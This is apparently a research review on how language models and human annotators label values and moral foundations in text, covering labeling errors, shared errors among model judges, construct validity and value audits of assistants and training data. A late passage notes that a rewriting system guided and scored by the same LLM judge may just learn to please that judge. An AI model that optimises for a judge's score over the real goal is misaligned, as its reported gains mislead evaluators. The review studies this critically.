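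The models also differed greatly in their errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, made relatively few such errors. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. Researchers therefore can't use one model's measured errors to correct another's.

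### Too much openness to change

The errors didn't cancel out when Chetvergov and colleagues merged the ten values into four broad groups. The share of texts labeled as openness to change (self-direction, stimulation or hedonism) was 4.9 percentage points too high. The share for conservation (security, conformity or tradition) was 3.0 points too low, and the share for self-transcendence (universalism or benevolence) was 1.8 points too low.

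GPT-4 had the same tendency in a study of posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) compared its labels with those of three experts on 1,000 posts, looking for serious mismatches, where GPT-4 and the experts had no broad group of values in common. GPT-4 gave the label openness to change to 9.9% of the posts that the experts labeled conservation and 10% of those they labeled self-transcendence. It moved at most 4.2% of the posts they labeled openness to any one other group.

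Many of the posts that GPT-4 and the experts labeled differently were about health, exhaustion or a longing for closeness. When people wrote that they wanted to be healthy, the experts labeled this as a concern for security, while GPT-4 seemed to treat it as self-improvement. It also seemed to treat struggling through a hard time as personal growth. GPT-4's labels for the health posts are defensible, and Milkova and Rudnev treat the experts' labels as a benchmark, not as the truth. But consistently choosing one of two defensible labels still changes the total for each value.

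### Do models see too many values?

In another part of the study, Milkova and Rudnev asked GPT-4 about one value at a time, using 200 posts for each value. GPT-4 found 89% of the cases that most of the experts had marked, but the experts confirmed only 44% of its labels. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that GPT-4 assigned values about twice as often as the experts did. For universalism, the same calculation gives more than five times as often.

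This seems to contradict the Russian confusion study, in which models used universalism too rarely. A likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A model that answers a separate yes/no question about each value can mark both universalism and benevolence, but a model that has to rank them can put only one first. The experts are also an unreliable reference for universalism, since their kappa in this part of the study was only .16.

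F1, the usual accuracy score, can hide over-labeling. Milkova and Rudnev also had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and crowd workers decide whether posts expressed any value. Both had an F1 of .65 against the experts' labels. The crowd workers marked about as many posts as the experts, while ChatGPT marked about 36% more, often because it mistook advertising and stock inspirational phrases for expressions of values.

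Language models sometimes under-label values instead. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, prompted models missed a lot of moral content, though a label counted as correct if even one annotator had marked it. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), three of the researchers assigned moral foundations to 40 survey questions. A jury of language models had labeled 10 of these "none", but the researchers used "none" for only 2 to 6, and more often chose equality or care.

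### When models label model-written text

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had people and models write morals for the same stories. The stories were plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries, each translated into 14 languages. People wrote 588 morals, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 392. The two models then labeled all the morals with Schwartz's ten values, using Chen and colleagues' prompt.

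GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the human-written morals but in only 2.6% of the model-written ones. For Gemini, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Adding up the percentages for the ten values gives the average number of values per moral.

| Morals written by | Values per moral, labeled by GPT-4o | Values per moral, labeled by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 | 2.91 |
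| Gemini | 1.22 | 2.82 |

The amount of value content found depends heavily on which model does the labeling. GPT-4o found security in 17% of the morals written by people, and Gemini found it in 65%. Wu and Piper emphasize that the two models ranked the values similarly and that both found more values in model-written morals. But the size of that difference varied with the labeling model. GPT-4o's morals expressed security more often than people's did, by 28 percentage points according to GPT-4o and 8 according to Gemini. For achievement, even the direction changed. GPT-4o found it less often in its own morals than in people's, while Gemini found it more often in GPT-4o's.

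Part of the difference between human and model morals is probably real. People wrote morals such as "Fate always finds you", which fits none of the ten values, while GPT-4o's morals for one story mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they were suspiciously similar to AI output. This may have widened the gap, but not by much. Even if every discarded moral had expressed a value, the share of human morals expressing none would have been about 32% without the replacements, instead of 35.9%.

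The rest of the difference could come from the labeling. Models may recognize values more easily in the abstract, explicit language that models tend to write. No person labeled the morals, so the study can't separate these explanations, and Wu and Piper advise against treating the labels as correct. A model's accuracy on human text may therefore not carry over to model-written text. If the model misses more values in human text, AI output will seem to express more values than human text even if it doesn't.

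Wu and Piper's figures also allow a partial check for self-preference, which here would mean that a model finds more values in its own text. GPT-4o found 0.52 more values per moral in its own text than in Gemini's. Gemini also found more values in GPT-4o's morals, though only 0.09 more per moral, which doesn't fit the simplest form of self-preference. One or both models may be favoring their own writing, or Gemini, which marks values very freely, may distinguish less between the two sets. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the paper's appendix names o4-mini, not GPT-4o, as the labeling model. A better test would have people label the same morals without knowing who wrote them.

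### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Small changes in a prompt's wording may matter little. Chen and colleagues reworded their prompt for moral foundations, changed the order of the foundations, and ran the same prompt five times. None of this changed GPT-4o-mini's AUC by more than about .02. AUC is the chance that a text expressing a foundation gets a higher score than one that doesn't.

This suggests that the model ranks texts consistently, but not that it assigns a consistent number of labels. If new wording raised the model's authority scores for every text, the ranking and the AUC could stay the same while the number of authority labels doubled. A related method, in which the model labeled the foundations one after another, provides stronger evidence of stability. Changing the order of the foundations changed F1 by no more than .03, and F1, unlike AUC, depends on how many labels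 the model assigns.

Changing the task itself has larger effects, such as the improvement Chen and colleagues got from asking about all the foundations together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that models' scores for a business plan also depended on whether they judged ten criteria together or separately. When models compared two business descriptions, swapping the order shifted the answers of all three models tested. Auditors who ask which of two passages is more compassionate should therefore expect order to matter more than it did in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the model judged one text at a time.

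More precise instructions can also help. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) asked models to detect passages that use moral values to support a demand. The models became more accurate after the instructions defined the values more clearly and set stricter rules for recognizing implied demands. *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) reduced false attributions of Schwartz values by repeatedly revising the prompts based on the models' errors. It also found that different models interpreted the values differently.

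There is less evidence about yes/no questions on values. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models' answers change with wording, option order and option names. The paper studies models' moral judgments rather than how they label values in text, but a tendency to answer "yes" would also make models label values as present too often.

### Are models worse outside English?

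The evidence that models label values less accurately in languages other than English is mixed. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas et al., 2025) tested two models on 3,000 tweets in four languages. About half of the tweets were hate speech. The table shows F1 for moral foundations, averaged over three kinds of prompt. A human annotator gave each tweet up to three labels, and a model's label counted as correct if it matched any of them.

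| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| English | .32 | .23 |
| Italian | .36 | .40 |
| Persian | .34 | .23 |
| Portuguese | .28 | .27 |

Trager and colleagues attribute the low scores for Persian and Portuguese to the models' limited exposure to those languages. But the English scores were about as low, so exposure can't be the whole explanation. The tweets came from different datasets on different subjects, and only the Portuguese ones had a second annotator. A low score could therefore reflect harder tweets or an unusual annotator. Labeling the same passages in several translations would be a fairer test.

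A model can also have a cultural slant without being less accurate overall. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, summarize research suggesting that training mostly on English text can skew models toward Western values, even when they work in other languages. The excess of openness to change in the two Russian studies fits this idea, since a model trained on a lot of English self-help writing might well label a post about exhaustion as personal growth. But neither study tested comparable English texts, so the same excess might appear there too. The research on Western values also mainly concerns which values models favor, and a model that favors independence could still recognize tradition accurately.

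None of these studies tested directly for political slant in value labels. Researchers could do so by attributing the same sentence to a left-wing party and then to a right-wing one. If a model labeled "we must protect our communities" as care in the first case and authority in the second, but human annotators did not, that would be evidence of slant.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

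Researchers often combine several models' labels, hoping that the errors will cancel out. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used a majority vote of five models to assign Schwartz values to survey questions, and treated unanimous labels as the most certain. Unanimous labels are less reliable if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three models each label 80% of passages correctly for compassion. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, half of each model's errors come from passages that mislead all three.

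| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51% | 63% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10% |
| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 14% |

With shared errors, the models agree more often, but their agreement is about nine times as likely to be wrong.

The Russian confusion study shows that models share errors about values. For 23 of the 100 universalism texts, at least 10 of the 20 models chose the label benevolence. If each model had made this error independently 29.5% of the time, only about 4 texts would have been mislabeled by that many models. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is no more reliable. When GPT-4 marked a value in a VKontakte post in all five runs, most of the experts agreed with it in only 58% of cases.

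The most precise estimates of shared error come from other kinds of labeling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If equally accurate models made errors independently, their unanimous answers would be right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items probably divided people too, so the majority answer may not be the only reasonable one.

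Kohli summarizes this as an effective number of votes, where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine models whose errors have an average correlation of .391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could never raise this number above 1 / .391, or about 2.6.

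Accurate models can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two AI responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones provided as much as 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. This extra independence didn't make the panel more accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the majority vote of the three accurate models.

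Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (.42) as among Google's Gemini models (.40). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model, another type of AI judge, had made with high confidence. The researchers could not tell whether the judges shared a flaw, such as reading too literally, or whether the human raters had followed unwritten conventions.

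## Do the labels measure the values they name?

If annotators and models can share mistakes, their agreement can't establish that a label measures compassion or justice. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. They use several methods to test construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure.

| Test | Question | What a valid compassion label would do |
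|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Do different methods agree? | Give results similar to another measure of compassion |
| Discriminant | Can the value be told apart from its neighbors? | Match measures of compassion better than measures of justice |
| Criterion | Does the label predict what theory says it should? | Help predict who volunteers or gives to charity |
| Structural | Do all the values relate to one another as theory says? | Put compassion close to justice and far from power |

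Value labels do best on the convergent test when researchers apply both methods to the same passage, as when language models and people label the same tweets. Even then, dictionary tools often fail the test. Results are much weaker when researchers compare the labels on a person's writing with that person's questionnaire answers.

### Do people's writings match their questionnaires?

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 online participants to write for six minutes about the values that guide their lives and to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire. A program found 16 themes in the essays by grouping words that tended to occur together. People who used more religious words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, as expected. But most of the 160 correlations between a theme and a questionnaire value were below .1.

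Boyd and colleagues blame the low correlations on the questionnaire, which can't record an answer like "be a good mother". But the themes weren't designed to match Schwartz's values, so the correlations were likely to be low even if both methods worked. Later studies made a fairer comparison by scoring people's writing for Schwartz's ten values, using the Personal Values Dictionary or a Chinese version of it.

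| Study | Writing | People | Average correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Facebook posts | Not comparable | .07 |
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Essays about values and behavior | Not comparable | .16 |
| Fischer and colleagues, first study | A positive experience and a challenge | 106 | .07 |
| Fischer and colleagues, second study | Seven central memories | 152 | .12 |
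| Fischer and colleagues, third study | Stories about ambiguous material | 150 | .01 |
| Chen and Ye | Guiding principles and desired activities | 230 | .07 |

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, consider their results in line with earlier validation studies, which also found very low correlations. A correlation of .12 means one measure accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the other. In *From Affect to Values* (Chen and Ye, 2025), the correlations for single values ranged from −.11 for security to .19 for stimulation, even though the researchers asked people directly about their principles and made the program account for negation.

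Moral foundations are somewhat easier to find in people's writing. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021) compared the Facebook posts of 2,691 people with their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. It tested whether word counts from the posts, or BERT's numerical representations of them, could predict the answers of people left out of the training data. The paper reports the percentage of variance explained, and the table gives its square root, which is roughly the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

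| Foundation | Original dictionary | Second dictionary | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .10 | .16 | .30 |
| Fairness | .05 | .08 | .18 |
| Loyalty | .11 | .17 | .34 |
| Authority | .13 | .22 | .43 |
| Purity | .15 | .32 | .46 |

This order is almost the reverse of the order for annotator agreement. Annotators of tweets agree best on care and fairness, but those two concerns are the hardest to detect from a person's posts. One likely reason is that nearly everyone cares about fairness, while concern for purity probably goes with religious belief, which affects what people write about. A label can therefore be a relatively reliable description of a passage and still reveal very little about its author.

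There is less evidence on how well language models infer people's values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then had a model predict their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. The predictions matched moderately well, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. This resembles the excess of openness to change in the Russian labeling studies. With only 20 people, the strength of the match is very uncertain. If the correlation were .40, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −.05 to .72. By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but people can find an inaccurate description convincing.

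### How low reliability limits validity

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose people's concern for care correlates at .60 with how much care their posts really express. The care questionnaire in Kennedy and colleagues' study had a reliability of .70. If one annotator's scores for the posts have a reliability of .30, the expected correlation is:

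.60 × √(.70 × .30) = .60 × .46 ≈ .27

Averaging three annotators' labels raises the reliability of the text scores to about .56 and the expected correlation to .38. With one annotator, even a perfect true correlation would appear as .46, so a low correlation alone does not prove that the labels measure the wrong thing.

But low reliability can't plausibly explain all of these results. In Fischer and colleagues' second study, the average reliability of the questionnaire scales was about .76. For a true correlation of .50 to appear as .12, the reliability of the text scores would have to be as low as (.12 / .50)² / .76, or about .08. The scores would then be almost pure noise, which is implausible given that people wrote an average of 2,000 words each. More likely, the dictionary was also measuring something else, such as the kinds of events people chose to describe.

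The questionnaire's reliability also does not explain why fairness was so much harder to predict than purity. Correcting for unreliability raises the BERT correlation for fairness from .18 to about .22 (.18 / √.64) and the one for purity from .46 to about .49 (.46 / √.87).

Researchers also have to use the right kind of reliability in the formula. Dictionary scores are perfectly repeatable for the same posts, but a measure of what a person values should also give similar scores for that person's posts from another month.

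### Can neighboring values be told apart?

Neighboring values overlap even in questionnaires. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes a Norwegian sample of 1,282 people in which care and fairness correlated at .61. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at .64 to .67, but with care and fairness at only .08 to .37. If the care and fairness scales had the same reliabilities as in Kennedy and colleagues' sample, .70 and .64, their true correlation would be .61 / √(.70 × .64), or about .91. On that estimate, people who care more than others about one usually care more about the other too, even though a passage can express just one of them.

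Labels taken from text should therefore not be expected to separate neighboring values completely, but each should correlate most strongly with the value it names. In Fischer and colleagues' first study, they often didn't. Use of tradition words correlated at .16 with self-reported tradition but at .26 with conformity. Use of security words correlated at .05 with self-reported security but at .24 with stimulation, which the theory treats as conflicting with security. In a sample of 106, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but many of the correlations with the wrong value were at least as large as those with the right one, and the researchers found no clear discriminant validity. Results were somewhat better in the second study, although security and conformity still failed.

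Chen and Ye's results for conservation (security, conformity and tradition) are similar. Words for these values did not correlate with self-reported conservation (−.01) but correlated at .22 with self-reported self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). The text scores for the two groups of values correlated with each other at .68, compared with .28 for the questionnaire scores. Chen and Ye suggest that this is partly because phrases such as "filial piety to parents" combine care for others with respect for tradition.

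This explanation makes the overlap less of a problem for labels that describe a passage. A sentence praising filial piety may express both values, in which case both labels are correct. But when models repeatedly label universalism as benevolence, they make a mistake, because they replace one value with the other.

### Do the scores form Schwartz's circle?

Schwartz's theory also predicts which values should go together. Researchers test this by turning the correlations between values into a map, with values that correlate strongly placed close together, and comparing the map with the theoretical circle. The usual measure of fit is a congruence coefficient, where d is the distance between two values on the map and t is the distance between them in the theory:

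congruence = Σ(d × t) / √(Σd² × Σt²)

Chen and Ye's text scores had a congruence of .91 for the ten values and .96 for the four broad groups. By the usual benchmarks, .85 to .94 means "fairly similar" and above .95 means "equal". Fischer and colleagues' first study had a congruence of .88.

These benchmarks are far too lenient, because distances are never negative and so even a wrong map gets a high score. Suppose the four broad groups belong at the corners of a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. If two neighboring groups swap places, two of the six distances stay at 1, and the other four change from 1 to 1.41 or from 1.41 to 1. The congruence is (2 × 1 + 4 × 1.41) / 8, or .96, so a map with two groups in the wrong places would still count as "equal" to the theory.

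With ten values evenly spaced around a circle, shuffling them at random gives an average congruence of about .89. Fischer and colleagues' .88 is therefore no evidence that the text scores form the predicted circle, and Chen and Ye's .91 is only slight evidence. The questionnaire in Chen and Ye's study reached .976, which is much stronger evidence. Fischer and colleagues' map also fits the theory poorly in its details. Achievement and power should be neighbors but were almost at opposite ends of one dimension, although benevolence and universalism were close together, as predicted, and so were tradition and conformity.

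The structure of values found in people may not apply to AI systems either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave moral surveys to models from different developers. Loyalty, authority and purity scores correlated with each other, as they do in people, but care and fairness scores didn't correlate strongly. Care scores correlated with authority and purity scores instead. The paper suggests that this is because all developers train their models to avoid toxic output. Researchers therefore shouldn't use correlations found in people to fill in missing information about a model's values.

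### Do labels predict behavior?

Boyd and colleagues' strongest argument for using text concerns criterion validity. They also asked people to write about what they had done in the past week, and found 27 themes, such as chores and seeing friends. Schwartz's questionnaire correlated at .1 or more with 6 of the 27, and the themes from the values essays correlated that strongly with 14. Only one or two of the questionnaire's 270 correlations would be this large by chance, and two or three of the essays' 432.

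However, this comparison favors the essays, because each person wrote both texts and people tend to reuse vocabulary. For example, the values theme about family and the behavior theme about family care both include the word "child". Boyd and colleagues removed shared words when they repeated the analysis on the posts of about 130,000 Facebook users, and the essay themes still did better. But related words remained, such as "God" and "Church" in one values theme and "Jesus" and "Worship" in one behavior theme. Predicting the second theme from the first shows that people have favorite topics, but it doesn't show that their values guide what they do.

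Other tests compare labels with something other than the writer's choice of words. Epstein and colleagues describe a study that used a model to build value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Users with less similar profiles disagreed with each other more. We would expect this if the profiles reflected values, but users with different profiles may also belong to rival communities that would argue anyway.

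Political ideology is the best-known criterion for moral foundations, but it is a poor test of dictionary scores because the result can reverse when researchers change dictionaries. Researchers who choose a dictionary because it produces the expected difference between liberals and conservatives can't then use that difference as evidence that the dictionary is valid.

### The text's values and the author's

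According to Trager and colleagues, the coding guide for the Reddit corpus describes moral expressions as "informationally rich indicators of individuals' moral values". Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that explicit moral words, at least, are weak indicators. People also choose their words to suit the situation. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) analyzed 687,360 tweets from members of Congress. According to Kennedy and colleagues' summary, Democrats used more moral language after Donald Trump's election in 2016, more likely because they had more to object to than because their values had suddenly changed.

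The question a researcher asks can have the same effect. Achievement ranked second in prominence among the values in the stories from Fischer and colleagues' first study, but fifth in the same students' questionnaires. The researchers had asked for a story about overcoming a great challenge, which is hard to tell without mentioning achievement.

Some collections also record how a text uses a value. For *The Moralization Corpus*, researchers searched German texts for about 3,000 moral words and asked whether each passage used a value to support a demand. A complaint that a mayor ignores child poverty while funding prestige projects counts, but a report that researchers collected data on child poverty does not. Every passage contained a word from the list, but only 18% of those outside the test set moralized in this sense.

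Two annotators agreed on whether a passage moralizes with a kappa of .71, higher than most results for moral foundations. But that is easier to decide than which value the passage invokes. One person labeled the value in each passage and another reviewed the labels, so there is no comparable measure of independent agreement on values.

Some labels were wrong despite a kappa of .71. Three experts later reread the test passages that others had labeled neutral and found 278 more moralizations. In a separate comparison on 150 passages, about half of which moralized according to the reference labels, student assistants marked 23–24% as moralizing, while experts averaged 38% and language models 59%. The researchers think people recognize more cases as they become familiar with the project's definition, which is broader than the everyday one. The label therefore depends partly on how well an annotator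 has learned that definition.

The corpus also records who makes a demand and who would benefit from it. At least 58% of the moralizations don't explicitly mention the person making the demand, so readers have to infer whose values are involved. Rehbein and colleagues' *Moral Framing in Politics* corpus similarly labels roles and moral foundations in parliamentary debates. *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning* (2021) does the same for tweets, and points out that assigning the roles takes political knowledge. Recording roles makes it possible to distinguish a politician who demands compassion from one who mocks an opponent for demanding it, but not to tell whether the first politician is sincere.

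### When the theory or the topic changes

The phrase "six moral foundations" can refer to two different lists. The first splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The second, which *The Moralization Corpus* and *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) use, keeps fairness whole and adds liberty. The two lists share only care, loyalty, authority and purity. A demand for freedom from government control has its own label in the second list but no obvious place in the first. Because the lists differ, a difference in the amount of "fairness" between two collections may come from the lists rather than the texts.

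Researchers can merge labels to make studies comparable, but this discards information. Yu and colleagues, for example, average equality and proportionality into one fairness score. Someone who scores 5 on equality and 1 on proportionality then gets the same fairness score as someone who scores 3 on both.

A label can still be useful if the theory behind it turns out to be wrong. Suppose psychologists concluded that purity is a mixture of religious belief and disgust rather than a basic moral concern. Annotators could still use "purity" to record whether a passage calls something sacred or degrading. The label would still validly describe the text, but it would no longer support the claim that the text appeals to a distinct part of moral psychology.

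The same label can also cover different concerns when the topic changes. In *The Moralization Corpus*, fairness made up 28% of the value labels in discussions among Wikipedia editors, compared with 16% overall. The editors were often arguing about equal treatment and whether others had followed the editing rules, whereas in court reports fairness was a principle of law. A researcher who counted only the labels might conclude that Wikipedia editors care unusually strongly about justice, when they may just have more procedural disputes.

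A classifier can also learn signs of a value that work for only one topic. *What does a text classifier learn about morality?* (2023) presents a method for comparing the moral language a classifier learns in different domains. It warns that training on one domain and then fine-tuning on another can improve the overall score while causing critical mistakes, especially when the new domain concerns minority groups. A single accuracy figure across topics can hide these mistakes, so researchers need to check the labels separately for each topic they plan to compare.

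### Is useful prediction enough?

One reply to these doubts is that a label can be useful without matching a real psychological category. If value profiles help predict which Reddit users will quarrel, a moderator may not care whether universalism is separate from benevolence. Predictions are also easier to check than construct validity, because the moderator can see whether the quarrels happen.

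This is a good defense if the claim is only about prediction. Kennedy and colleagues' BERT model predicted concern for purity better than either moral dictionary did, but it used all of people's language, not just their moral language. If it relied partly on signs of churchgoing, it could help estimate the concerns of similar Facebook users and still be useless for deciding whether a particular post expresses concern for purity. It might also fail for people who care about purity for nonreligious reasons.

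How well a label predicts behavior has to be tested again for each new group of people and each new use. Accurate prediction also can't justify the label's name. A score that predicts donations may help a charity choose whom to contact, but it could predict them equally well by reflecting wealth or frequent posting instead of compassion, so the prediction alone gives the charity no reason to call those people compassionate.

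## Can value audits and model evaluations rely on these labels?

A value audit labels a body of text, or a model's answers, to report which values they express. Labels of the quality found so far can support broad findings, such as that justice rarely comes up in a training dataset. They can support claims about small differences between AI systems only if researchers know that the annotator makes the same errors on each system. They are least reliable for single passages. An audit's reliability also depends on how people checked its labels, and the highest score among the audits below comes from one of the weakest checks.

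### The values an assistant expresses

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that a model classified as requiring subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant had shown in each conversation, using any labels of one to four words instead of choosing from a fixed list. This produced 3,307 different values, which the researchers grouped into five categories: practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective and personal.

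Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all labels. The most common individual labels were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude usually supported the values users expressed and strongly resisted them in only 3.0% of conversations, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have named, then decided whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. They accepted 79 of the 80 lists (98.8%), but with a sample this small, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 93%. Huang and colleagues did not test whether two reviewers would reach the same verdict, which they name as a limitation. For privacy reasons, nobody could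 read the conversations in the main sample, and conversations submitted as feedback may not be typical.

Even if every label is defensible, the percentages partly measure how readily the labeling model uses particular words. The 23.4% for helpfulness is therefore not the share of conversations in which Claude was helpful. The model named about four values per conversation, and many others would often have fit as well. In one published example, an assistant shortened product titles for an online shop, and the model's labels were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. It could as easily have chosen professionalism or accuracy. The five broad categories should be less sensitive to word choice, since near-synonyms will usually fall into the same category.

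The share of conversations found to contain user values also depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 45.1% with a prompt that asked only for values users had stated explicitly, and 64.3% with one that also counted values they strongly implied. The second prompt was used to classify how Claude responded to users' values.

Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasizes it, though they think Claude may also be better at recognizing the principles behind its own answers. They had trouble deciding whose values to record when Claude writes something on request. If Claude writes a prayer, "religious devotion" describes the prayer but much less clearly describes Claude. The labeling model also tended to classify Claude as strongly supporting a user's values when Claude had only written persuasive text for that user, so the reported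 28.2% rate of strong support is probably too high.

### The values in training data

Companies train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses examples of answers that people or other models have rated. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets intended for this kind of training. They compiled seven values from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy and ethics. Five researchers then labeled 6,501 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, choosing the one value that best fit each conversation. The team trained RoBERTa on these labels and used it to label about 410,000 texts from all three datasets.

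They found that all three datasets were mostly about information, with "wisdom/knowledge" the most common value in each. The category for justice and human and animal rights was the rarest, at 1.76% of the Anthropic data, 0.17% of the Alpaca GPT-4 data and 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT data.

The five researchers separately labeled the same 200 conversations and reached an alpha of .85, which is higher than almost any result for moral foundations or Schwartz values. They reached it only after several rounds of discussion and practice, and a new team would find some of the distinctions hard to guess. For example, a question about where to get a flu vaccination counted as information seeking, while a question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds counted as well-being.

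People also checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct. Obi and colleagues don't report whether the checkers saw the classifier's label before deciding. The check also provides very little evidence about the justice labels, because a random sample of 500 would include only about seven of them.

The researchers labeled 3.12% of their random sample from the Anthropic data as justice, but the classifier gave that label to only 1.76% of the whole dataset. The standard error of the first figure is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The classifier seems to undercount justice by more than 40%, even on the kind of text it was trained on.

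The finding that justice is rare holds despite this error. If the classifier missed nine out of ten justice texts in the WebGPT data, the true share would still be only about 0.4%. How this rarity affects a model trained on the data is less clear. In one conversation labeled as justice, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant only asks whether the user is sure. In another, labeled as civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the answer people preferred goes along with the request. Because these labels describe the values a conversation involves, whether or not the answer endorses them, more justice labels wouldn't necessarily mean that a model trained on the data would learn to be just.

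Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones would be more informative, and the Anthropic data contain both. The classifier found almost no difference between the two sets. Justice made up 1.76% of each, and wisdom/knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred set and 33.71% of the rejected one. People may have chosen answers for reasons unrelated to these values. Or the classifier may have missed the differences, because each pair begins with the same conversation and it processes at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. In a longer conversation, that limit may cut off the text before the answers begin.

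Obi and colleagues say a different list of values might lead to a different interpretation of the data. They ask users to treat the classifier's labels as a guide to choosing better training data, not as absolutes.

### Comparing models

Researchers can compare models by labeling each model's answers, or by labeling a set of options in advance and recording which ones each model chooses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used the first method to test whether a model's advice matches its own ratings of which values that advice should encourage. For each situation, the model rated Schwartz's ten original values, then wrote the advice once directly and once after reasoning in steps. An LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores text) marked each value in the advice as encouraged, discouraged, neutral or absent. The table shows how well each model's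 advice matched its ratings, measured by macro F1 on 500 situations.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .453 | .415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .477 | .498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .477 | .432 |
| Qwen3 8B | .442 | .399 |

Rakshit and colleagues conclude that reasoning often makes models less faithful to their stated values. They checked the judge's labels against labels that two people had agreed on for a sample of texts (240 according to the main text, 160 according to the appendix), and found a kappa of about .62. The two people had matched each other with a kappa of .81 on a separate sample, so the judge was probably a worse annotator than a second person would have been. The researchers had also revised the judge's definitions to bring its labels closer to those of the human annotators.

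Statistical tests show that the drops of about .04 are unlikely to be due to the choice of situations, but the tests can't detect whether the judge treats the two kinds of advice differently. The judge was told to mark a value as neutral if the advice merely weighs several options. If reasoning makes a model's advice more balanced, its score will fall even if the same values are present. Rakshit and colleagues also report that some values, such as achievement, often appear in a model's reasoning but not in its advice. Part of this could come from the judge, which was told to leave out any value it was unsure about. Values are likely to be explicit in reasoning but may only be implied in advice. Separate kappas for reasoning, direct advice and advice after reasoning would help show whether the judge contributes to these differences.

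Rakshit and colleagues also built a system that repeatedly rewrites advice to better fit the model's stated values. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's score from .451 to .577, but the same judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, so the system may have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. They acknowledge this problem and had people compare the original and rewritten advice without knowing which was which. People preferred the version with two rounds of rewriting in 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This is evidence that the rewriting brought an improvement, but it doesn't confirm the size of the increase in score.

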